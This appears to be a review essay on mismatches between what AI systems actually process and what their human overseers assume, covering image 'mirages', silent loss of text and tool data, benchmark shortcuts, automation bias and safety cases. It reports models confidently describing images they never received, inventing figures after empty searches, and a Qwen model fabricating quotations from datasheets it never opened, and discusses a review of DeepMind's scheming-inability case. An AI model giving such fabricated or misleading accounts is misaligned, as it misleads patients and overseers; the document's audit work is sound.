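# Mismatch between AI capabilities and human expectations in safety audits of high-risk systems

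## What the gap is and why a safety assessment depends on it

A patient photographs a mole and asks an AI system about it, but the picture fails to upload and no error message appears. The system describes the mole anyway and suggests it may be melanoma.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) present this in *Mirage* as a hypothetical example. They had reason to worry, because when they asked Google's Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose medical images that they never attached, melanoma was among its most frequent diagnoses.

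The gap is the difference between what an AI system can process or do and what its overseers assume it can. An overseer is a person, such as a driver, clinician or reviewer, whose job is to notice when the system is wrong. For example, an overseer may trust an answer that the system gave without a picture, falsely believing that it had one to work from. Hospitals, carmakers and government agencies run many AI systems under human supervision, and the argument for allowing this usually depends on overseers noticing the systems' mistakes.

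Overseers let errors through when they overestimate a system and reject correct output when they underestimate it. Assessors who underestimate it may never test for an ability they don't know it has. Too much suspicion can also lead to worse decisions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites research in which people who knew more about AI were also more prone to distrust its advice excessively, and made less accurate decisions as a result.

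### Four beliefs that can be wrong

The most basic belief is about what input reaches the model. Software between the model and a camera or hospital database can drop an image and pass on only the text that came with it. A separate belief is about what evidence the system uses. Even if the image arrives intact, the system may base its answer on the wording of the question or the patient's age. People also have beliefs about which cases the system can handle, and when it has done well on one kind, they are inclined to expect the same on another. Finally, managers and assessors believe that somebody will notice when the system fails, often without having checked.

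An assessor who confirms one of these four beliefs learns rather little about the other three. A server log can prove that a scan reached the model without showing whether the answer depended on the scan. A system that reads adults' scans properly may fail on children's. A system whose weaknesses everyone understands can still do harm if the person checking its answers has only a few seconds per case.

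### How the gap differs from poor performance

A system can perform badly without any gap between its capabilities and people's expectations, because everyone involved may know that it performs badly. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied this related problem in *AI Mismatches*. They define an "AI mismatch" as the distance between the performance a task requires and the performance a model can realistically reach, given its data and the difficulty of the inference. Speech recognition is one of their examples. Moderate accuracy is enough for a voicemail, where the reader can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter.

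The team assembled 774 AI cases, most of which are not cases of harm. They include 449 industry case studies and about 64 widely used applications. For the rest, the team drew 478 cases of harm, excluding deliberate misuse, from two public incident databases and the academic literature, then merged similar ones into 261. From these cases the team derived seven three-by-three grids, each comparing two factors, such as expected and required performance.

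One of their comparisons is between two tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that use public administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers decide whether to investigate a family, and an error there can split a family or leave a child in danger. Hello Baby uses its estimate to offer services to the parents of newborns, who can decline them. The records are patchy in both cases, but only the screening tool needs to perform better than such records are likely to allow.

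A mismatch is a difference between a system and what its task requires, while the gap is a difference between a system and what someone believes about it. A court reporter who knows that the software is poor and corrects every line has a mismatch but no gap. A radiologist who wrongly assumes that a program that works well on adults works as well on children has a gap, even if the program meets every requirement its developer set. Saxena and colleagues touch on beliefs in two of their grids, which cover how often users expect errors and how easily anyone can detect them. But the grids are a design aid. The researchers placed the cases by their own judgement and call their assessment of the method preliminary.

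Accountants have an "audit expectation gap" too, but that term concerns what the public thinks auditors do.

### Safety audits and safety cases

A safety audit is a structured examination of whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include checking specific claims and measuring how the system behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies building the most capable models, calls the first verification and the second evaluation. Developers can examine their own systems and have the best access to them, but they also want to release the product, which puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow the scope or sign off early. Outside auditors don't have that conflict, but they often can't see enough to judge the risk.

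*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes levels of audit, with auditors at higher levels accepting fewer assumptions and checking more claims directly. This is a useful way to think about the gap, because "the overseers understand this system" is also an assumption that an auditor can test or take on trust. But an audit of the developer won't show whether they do, because the proposal leaves the behaviour of systems in particular high-risk settings, where drivers and clinicians work, to separate assessments.

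Safety audits often examine a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Defence and other hazardous industries have used safety cases for a long time. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), suitably qualified and experienced staff write the documents, and independent reviewers check them where necessary. The case then goes for approval within the project and, for some systems, to an outside regulator. The guidance also allows a project to proceed with "caveats", limits on use that make up for missing safety information. Project leaders must then consider how the limits will be enforced and how the people who need to know will learn of them, because a limit gives no protection if the overseer doesn't know about it.

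Safety in this sense always depends on where a system is used. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, ties the safety argument to a specific application in a specific operating environment. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which developers design a system, such as road type, weather or patient group. Saxena and colleagues contrast the face scan that unlocks a phone with facial recognition for surveillance. The phone matches one face against saved data, while surveillance software has to pick a person out of many, in uncertain light and from odd angles, and makes more errors. Test results for phone unlocking are therefore very little help in predicting how accurate surveillance software will be.

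The gap can undermine a safety case in different ways, depending on the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists claims that a system is safe only under stated constraints, which protect no one if overseers unknowingly use the system outside them. It also lists claims that a system is safe because its design restricts its abilities, which fail if the system can do more than its assessors think.

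Assessors can use three kinds of evidence. Documents such as specifications, hazard analyses and incident logs show what the developer assumed. Technical tests measure how often the system fails under chosen conditions. User trials show what overseers do when it fails. A safety case can include many documents and test results without any evidence about the overseers.

The results of technical tests also depend on how the tester words the question. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 about a "skin mole" in the voice of a 65-year-old white man, with no image attached, and the model answered "melanoma" in 94 of 100 runs. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, the model declined to diagnose every time. A tester who tried only "skin lesion" would have recorded a pass.

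A developer's own safety case can offer just as little support for relying on people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. The reviewers objected that the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight involved in operation. They added that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review, and that the people reviewing it face alert fatigue and time pressure. DeepMind itself had raised related doubts. The reviewers also objected to justifying deployment by tests of the product alone, which industries such as aviation and medical devices never accept as sufficient.

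### Why a monitor is badly placed to rescue a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and neglect evidence against it. Hoffmann lists failures of human oversight as one of six routes to AI harm and describes a case from Britain. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition software to find people who had sat an English test on behalf of immigrants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have raised questions about the software. Although two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

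Hoffmann attributes this to automation bias and to anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first answer one receives. This is an inference, because it is unclear what training the reviewers had. The account also gives no count of real cheats, so it can't be used to calculate a catch rate, the share of the software's failures that the reviewers noticed and corrected in time.

Overseers can also let an error through without believing the output. Hoffmann's other example is NarxCare, software that scores American patients for their risk of opioid misuse. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, because in some states police can look at the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors. Some of those doctors may know that a score is wrong, in which case better information about the software would do little for their patients.

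The deeper difficulty predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

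Taking over manual control requires skill, and manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like a beginner. It also requires a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and the process probably needs unusual handling when they take over.

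Monitoring is no easier. According to vigilance research going back to 1950, which Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. An automatic controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control.

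Bainbridge also saw a problem with having operators check a computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. But the plant may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Distrusting the computer does not solve the problem either. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

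Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and the plants it describes are long out of date. In *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked at later cases and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Because they worked from published or reported cases, they could not say how widespread the problems were.

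### What a wrong belief does to the numbers

A short formula connects the overseer's belief to the harm:

harmful failures = critical cases × failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

Critical cases are those where an uncorrected error would cause harm. The failure rate is the share of critical cases that the system gets wrong.

A machine that fails in 2% of 10,000 critical cases fails 200 times. If the safety case assumes that overseers catch 90% of these failures, it expects 20 to get through. If a trial then shows that overseers catch only 40%, the expected number rises to 120, six times as many, even though the machine has not changed. The developer would have to cut the machine's failure rate to about 0.33% to get back to 20 without improving oversight. Even a small error in a high assumed catch rate matters, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of failures that get through.

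These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative. The gap can also make the estimated failure rate wrong. Suppose the developer measured a 2% failure rate on complete images, but in service some images never arrive and the true rate is 4%. With a catch rate of 40%, 240 failures get through, twelve times the original estimate of 20.

Multiplying two averages can also give the wrong result, because the rates may not be independent. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases have poor images, and in those cases the system fails more often and overseers are less likely to notice its failures.

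| | Clear images | Poor images | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.5% | 8% | 2% |
| Failures | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Uncaught failures | 4 | 112 | 116 |

An auditor who averages the two catch rates over all cases gets 78% and expects 44 uncaught failures. The true number is 116, because most failures happen where the catch rate is lower. There is some reason to expect this pattern. People judge an answer partly by how it looks, and Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of absent images looked no different from descriptions of real ones, so the usual warning signs are missing when an overseer needs them.

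The failure rate and the overseers' catch rate can also move together over time. Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. If a developer halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and the reassured overseers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the number of uncaught failures stays at 40 per 10,000 cases. Bainbridge gave reasons for the link but reported no measured correlation, so only a trial in a given hospital or car can establish how large the effect is there. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

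## Answers given without the input they are thought to rest on

Researchers have studied missing input most closely for images, where the test is simple. They ask a model about a picture without providing it and see what the model writes.

### Describing images that never arrived

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes, without any sign of doubt, an image that the model never received. They distinguish this from hallucination, the usual word for invented detail, such as a fracture added to an X-ray that the model did receive. The final answer in a mirage can still be right.

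Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays to handwriting and satellite views. Each question assumes there is an image, for example "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the researchers sent it with no image and no other instructions. GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

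The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages (answers describing images they had not been given) more than 60% of the time on average. Without an image, Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Gemini-3-Pro's melanoma diagnoses came from a separate test, in which the researchers asked it 200 times about each of five missing images: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. Each prompt stated that it had one attachment, to imitate the information that software sends with a real image. The results therefore describe a system whose software indicates that an image is attached but doesn't supply it. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the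 most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Besides melanoma, these included carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

A false alarm of this kind may prompt someone to recheck the ECG, but false reassurance probably won't. The models also gave false reassurance. In reply to one Phantom-0 question, GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report stating that a chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality, although the model had never received the X-ray.

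The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt and the interface. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90–100% of the time. Models gave fewer mirages in ordinary chat windows than through the APIs that developers use, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference. An assessor who tries a few questions in a chat window may therefore see a much lower rate than a hospital's own software would produce.

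These models date from 2025, and the percentages may not hold for their successors. The behaviour did not disappear with that generation, since Vohra's melanoma answers came from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor still needs to repeat the test on the version in use.

### What a benchmark score can hide

Developers usually show that a model can read images by reporting its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six such benchmarks with the images and again without them. They define the mirage score as a ratio:

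mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

MicroVQA is a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, was about 0.71. Across models and benchmarks, the average score was between 0.7 and 0.8. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, with the medical ones towards the top.

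The ratio does not correct for random guessing. If each MicroVQA question has five options, guessing gets 20% right, which alone would produce a mirage score of 0.33. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers GPT-5.1's score to 0.57, which is still more than half of the model's above-chance accuracy. Yes/no questions need a larger correction because guessing gets half of them right.

The researchers also built a model that could not use images. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model that is small by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

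The small model was trained on questions from the same benchmark and learned which answers tend to go with which wording. If a model can get the top score without seeing the X-rays, that score is poor evidence that a model can read them. The small model's success doesn't show that the larger models work the same way.

### How to run an input ablation

Input ablation is a test that removes or alters one input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For a system that reads images, an auditor can run it like this:

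1. Choose cases that a competent person could not answer without the image, and write down what the system should do when the image is missing. Normally it should ask for the image or decline to answer.
2. Run the complete cases several times to learn how much the answers vary anyway.
3. Remove the image and change nothing else. Keep any line that tells the model it has an attachment.
4. Put a blank image in its place, then a real image of the same kind from a different case.
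5. Count the confident answers to missing, blank and wrong images. Also count the complete cases in which the system refused to answer.
6. Repeat with other wordings, since Vohra's results for "mole" and "lesion" differed completely.

The auditor should remove the image and test the whole system as people will use it, because the surrounding software may add text or block a request before it reaches the model. Swapping the image matters as much as removing it, since a system may correctly decline to answer when the X-ray is missing but still accept another patient's X-ray as the right one. If the answer changes with the image, the image has some influence, but the system may still be relying on a shortcut such as a label in the corner.

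In step 3, telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess can lower its accuracy. Benchmark designers have often used this kind of prompt to find questions that need no image, but when Asadi and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.1, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five.

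A designer who tests questions by telling the model to guess will therefore keep questions that the model can answer from the text. The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were there, and answers more conservatively when told to guess. They did not examine its internal workings to confirm this. The instruction also makes the test less relevant to an audit, because the model isn't told when software loses an image in actual use.

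### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. They run every model they are comparing without images, discard any question that at least one model answers correctly, and then test all the models on the remaining questions with images. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of the 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The ranking of the models changed on two of three benchmarks.

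GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is worse than random guessing among five options, partly because the filter removes questions where the text points to the right answer and keeps those where the text points to a wrong one. The score therefore does not mean that GPT-5.1 gets only 15% of image questions right in general.

B-Clean also removes questions that require the image when a model happens to guess the answer. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so about half of these questions would be lost. The researchers therefore describe B-Clean scores as only relative. The scores can be used to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, but not outside models, and no safety case should quote a B-Clean score as an error rate.

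The researchers object that the usual score does not measure how much the images help. They do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid. The images evidently helped GPT-5.1, which scored nearly 18 percentage points higher on MicroVQA with them than without them.

### Teaching models to decline

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to the way developers train image-reading models. During training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and it incurs a penalty for giving the correct answer A a low probability. The researchers compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them:

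penalty when ignoring images − penalty when using them = I(A; V | Q)

The term on the right, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If half the answers are yes, it adds one bit of information per question. If 99% are yes, it adds only about 0.08 bits, so a model that ignores the image loses very little. The training data also contain no questions with absent or mismatched images, so nothing rewards a model for declining to answer. The equation concerns ideal models and does not predict how often a real one will produce a mirage.

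*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model sometimes answers from patterns in the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Better-written questions might prevent the first kind of mirage but not the second. The study found traces of mirage-like behaviour in the internal activity of two open models, but it presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leaves causal tests to later work.

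Ahmed's team tried to fix the problem by first training the models to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. They then paired each question with its proper image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. They applied this training to ten open models, some more than once with different random starting conditions. On 1,000 new questions, each shown in the same four ways, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

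For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results over four training runs were:

| Image shown | What the figure counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different kind | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method nearly eliminated mirages about black images but left most of those about wrong images of the same kind, which in a hospital would include another patient's chest X-ray. It also made the model refuse more good images. False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% over the four runs and reached 44.3% in one run of a different model. Developers can adjust the balance between mirages and false refusals after training, but overseers who meet many needless refusals may start looking for ways to bypass them.

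In one comparison experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions with correct images only, and its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images still left the rate at 77.3%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own complete records should therefore repeat the ablation test afterwards, even if accuracy has improved.

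The team's mirage rates are probably too high. When people labelled 420 of the replies, they disagreed with about 40% of the mirages that the main automated judge had reported. A version of the Phantom-0 study's judging method did worse: about half of the mirages it reported were wrong. This is probably partly because it also counts accurate descriptions of a wrong image as mirages, a case that does not occur in Phantom-0.

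### How text goes missing on its way to the model

Silent input loss occurs when part of the input never reaches the model and no error message appears. It affects text as well as images. When someone asks a question about a document, a program called a parser first turns the file into plain text. That text must then fit into the model's context window, which is the amount it can take in at once. Many systems also let the model make tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a database. Information can be lost at any of these points.

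| Stage | What can go wrong | Why there is no error message |
|---|---|---|
| File | The upload fails or the user attaches an old version | The question itself still arrives |
| Parser | Colours, footnotes or tracked changes disappear | The remaining text is readable |
| Context window | Software cuts a long document to fit | The shortened text is still valid input |
| Tool call | A database does not recognise a search term | The database reports success and returns nothing |
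| Answer | The model answers without opening the document | The answer has the required format |

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, examined formatting that is lost when documents are parsed. People who write policies often put important requirements in red or highlight them, and many parsers keep the words but drop the colour. In a scan of 6,462 Word files, 32.8% contained deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that stated an obligation.

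The researchers then gave a model 76 policy documents and asked it to list every requirement that each document's author had singled out. They took the correct answers from the formatting data in the Word files. They scored the lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a list is both complete and free of wrong entries. The model scored 0.690 with the researchers' own parser, which labels the formatting, and 0.586 with an existing tool that keeps formatting. It scored 0.150 with docling, a converter made for AI systems, and 0.075 with plain text.

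A low score for plain text is almost inevitable, because the task concerns markings that plain text does not contain. With docling's text, the model guessed instead of reporting that the markings were missing. It wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements, compared with 1.1% with the researchers' parser. Plain text scored 0.075 or less with all six models the researchers tried, so a better model would not have solved the problem.

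The researchers had an interest in their own parser doing well, although a fixed matching rule did the scoring. Such losses are also easy to miss. Their parser had been dropping headers, footnotes and tracked changes, which they discovered only when they ran it on an outside benchmark. In a small check of 28 tracked edits, plain-text extraction kept only the old value in three. If that value were a maximum dose, nothing in the model's input would show that it was out of date.

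When the input is long, text that reaches the model can still have too little effect on the answer. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models generally did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. These models are long obsolete, so the results don't show current error rates, but an auditor can still use the method by moving the decisive passage to different positions in the input.

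### When a query fails without an error

Tool calls can lose information even if the model receives everything the tool returns. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and employer, which reported success for each of the following searches. A search for "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search for "vice_president" returned none, because the service did not recognise the term. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people.

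An empty result might make a careful user suspicious, but the 160,884 names are harder to question because nothing about them shows that they answer a different query.

The study used 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors to find out when this happens. For each setting, it compared a search without the setting, a search with a valid value and a search with a slightly wrong value. If the wrong value gave the same results as no value, the service had discarded it. The outcome depended on how the vendor had published the rules. None of 111 wrong requests failed silently where software could check the permitted values automatically, but 44 of 61 did where the rules existed only as a sentence for human readers.

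In all but one of the 111 cases, the error came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them to the vendors. The authors are affiliated with Monid, and their sample covers cheap commercial data services, so it is weak evidence of how often hospital databases fail this way. The same failure could easily happen there, though. If a database returned an empty allergy list for a term it didn't recognise, the patient would look exactly like one with no allergies.

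Li and colleagues also observed how twelve models used these services. One setting had at least eighteen permitted values, but its description gave only one example, and in all 88 attempts the models used a value that failed. In 94 longer runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another search term in only 11 and never recovered the data. In 41% of the runs they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Most replies expressed some caution, but that leaves the user to resolve the problem with even less information about the search than the model had.

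Listing the permitted values in a form that software can check reduced the failures on that setting from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This does not prevent every silent failure. On another service, when asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" ones in all 23 attempts, because the description mentioned only "used or new". The search returned cars, so a test that looks for empty or unchanged results would miss the error.

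### Medical questions with details left out

Sometimes the software all works, but the information is missing because the patient never gave it. Afrasyab (2026) tested this case in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, using 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical dialogues. He cut off the second half of the user's last message and checked whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash noted the gap, asked a question or expressed suitable doubt.

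With GPT-5.5 as the only judge, the models gave overconfident answers in 6% to 28% of the conversations. When models from other companies judged each model, the range was 8% to 33%. GPT-5.5's own rate rose from 14% to 30%, partly because it was the most lenient judge overall and perhaps also because it favoured its own answers.

Two independent clinicians then assessed a sample of 50 answers. One accepted 52% as appropriate and the other 70%, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%. An audit that leaves this judgement to an AI model may therefore report fewer unsafe answers than a doctor would. Because the clinicians also disagreed with each other, auditors should define suitable caution before scoring begins.

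The study is small, and cutting messages automatically produced some poor test cases. Of the 33 different prompts behind the clinicians' sample, 14 still contained enough information to answer. The test may also have been too easy, because 24 of the prompts stopped in the middle of a word, a clue to missing information that would be absent if a patient simply forgot to mention a medicine.

Afrasyab ran a second test on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams. The models scored between 92% and 96% on the full questions. He then removed the description of the patient and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The instructions told the models that they could choose such an option, but they were still overconfident in 10% to 20% of cases, picking a specific medical answer.

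The same test gave rates of 86% to 92% on another benchmark, MedMCQA, but the short questions there often made sense without the removed part. A missing-information test depends on evidence that the missing part was necessary. In a clinical audit, doctors should therefore choose which fact to remove and confirm that no safe answer is possible without it.

### Checking the input and the tool records

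Most routine checks compare the output with a known correct answer, verify its format or examine the reasoning behind it. None of these reliably reveals a missing input, because an answer given without the input can still be correct and its reasoning looks normal. Zhao and colleagues found that models still gave well-formed answers about documents stripped of their markings, and these answers would also have passed a simple word count.

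Checks on the input can catch some losses before the model gives an answer that hides them. Ordinary software can count the attachments, compare the patient's identity on the scan with that in the request, and stop if they don't match. For documents, Zhao's team recommend building checks into the parser. One check in their own program confirms that every marking it recovers belongs to an actual piece of text, and this exposed an error in a table they had already published. For databases, repeating a search without the filter helps distinguish an empty category from a term the database does not recognise.

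A system can also run the request with and without the image and compare the answers before releasing one. Asadi and colleagues report that in a companion study of heart-imaging systems, such checks reduced the mirage rate to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs add time and cost, but unlike an attachment count, they test whether the image affected the answer.

When a model has to fetch information itself, the record of its tool calls can also show whether it did. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a system at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. During development, a Qwen model passed the accuracy check on every item without opening a datasheet, and made up the passages it was supposed to quote. A setting meant to guarantee well-formed answers had prevented it from calling tools. The model may have known the values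 from its training, and a later review found that the prompts had leaked the answers.

The researchers then wrote two rules that use only the tool records. One flags a run if the model never opened the datasheet. The other flags a run if the model opened it but never searched the text or extracted a table, the usual ways to confirm a value. To test the rules, they planted 50 failures by withholding the necessary tools while keeping the final value correct. The rules flagged all 50, while comparing values found none.

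That perfect score was guaranteed, because the planted failures removed exactly the tools that the rules check for. The number of false alarms is more informative. The rules raised none in 207 normal runs, but those runs repeated the same 25 items, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per item.

They also tested a failure that the rules cannot detect. In 100 runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 could use the tools normally, but the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The models usually declined to answer. All eight answers they gave were wrong, and six of those came from reading the wrong datasheet correctly. The tool records looked normal, as a server log would if a hospital sent a model the wrong patient's scan.

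Comparing a model's quotations with the intended document can help detect answers based on the wrong one. In 11 of the wrong-datasheet runs, the model had saved a quotation. None of these quotations appeared in the right datasheet, so the check flagged all 11 runs. The check needs a trustworthy copy of the right document, and it can also flag a correct answer if the model paraphrases its source.

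There is little evidence from real use. Engineers at Infineon had run 126 extraction jobs when Ye and Lin wrote, but the system had kept detailed tool records for only 17, and no rule had flagged any of those. A person reading a record noticed that the Qwen model had never opened the datasheet.

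## Right answers drawn from the wrong evidence

Even when the right scan reaches the model and affects the answer, the model may be using the wrong part of the scan. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not the evidence the model is supposed to use. Alex DeGrave, who studied the problem at the University of Washington, gave an example in an article by the university's Allen School (2021). A system meant to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays might detect that a patient is elderly and report a higher chance of infection because of their age. A doctor reading the result would assume that the system had found signs of disease in the lungs.

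Shortcuts arise from the way developers train these systems. They feed a neural network thousands of labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The network can learn to rely on any feature that helps predict the label, whether that feature is a shadow on the lung, a tube, a printed letter or the blur of a particular scanner.

Developers typically train a model on most of a collection of images and test it on the rest, so anything that coincides with the disease in the training images also coincides with it in the test images. In the extreme case, every image of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every image of a healthy patient comes from another. A model that recognises the hospital would then give the same test answers as one that recognises the disease, even if developers added more images from the same two hospitals.

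### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible and scored the two groups separately.

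AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. This model's overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results for similar models. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the model ranked the wrong patient higher in about 6% of pairs when there was a drain and 23% when there wasn't. Its alarms were correct 90% of the time with drains and 60% without.

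An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, but patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are at much less risk. These patients made up 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly reflected how well the model did on them. A hospital that relied on that score and installed the model to find new cases would get performance closer to 0.77.

The difference between the groups does not prove that the model was detecting drains. Doctors may put drains in larger collapses, which are easier to see, and the labels may be more accurate for treated patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers more direct evidence from two datasets. Its models consistently gave higher scores for a collapsed lung when the X-ray showed a drain, even when the X-ray was labelled as showing no collapse. This is hard to explain unless the drain itself raises the score.

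### COVID-19 detectors at other hospitals

In 2020, several research groups reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what they had learned.

The first dataset was built in a common way, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from ChestX-ray14, which draws on a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also predicted the disease. The second dataset seemed safer because all its X-rays came from the same region of Spain, but the positive and negative images still came from different collections.

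DeGrave's thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives the full results. The model trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The model trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first dataset. The first model lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Nine other model designs also did worse on outside images.

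The researchers then edited X-rays to find out what the models were using. Radiographers put a small marker on an X-ray to show left or right, and the style of marker differed between the sources. When the researchers gave one negative X-ray the marker from a positive one, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. They also made 1,000 swaps using random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect.

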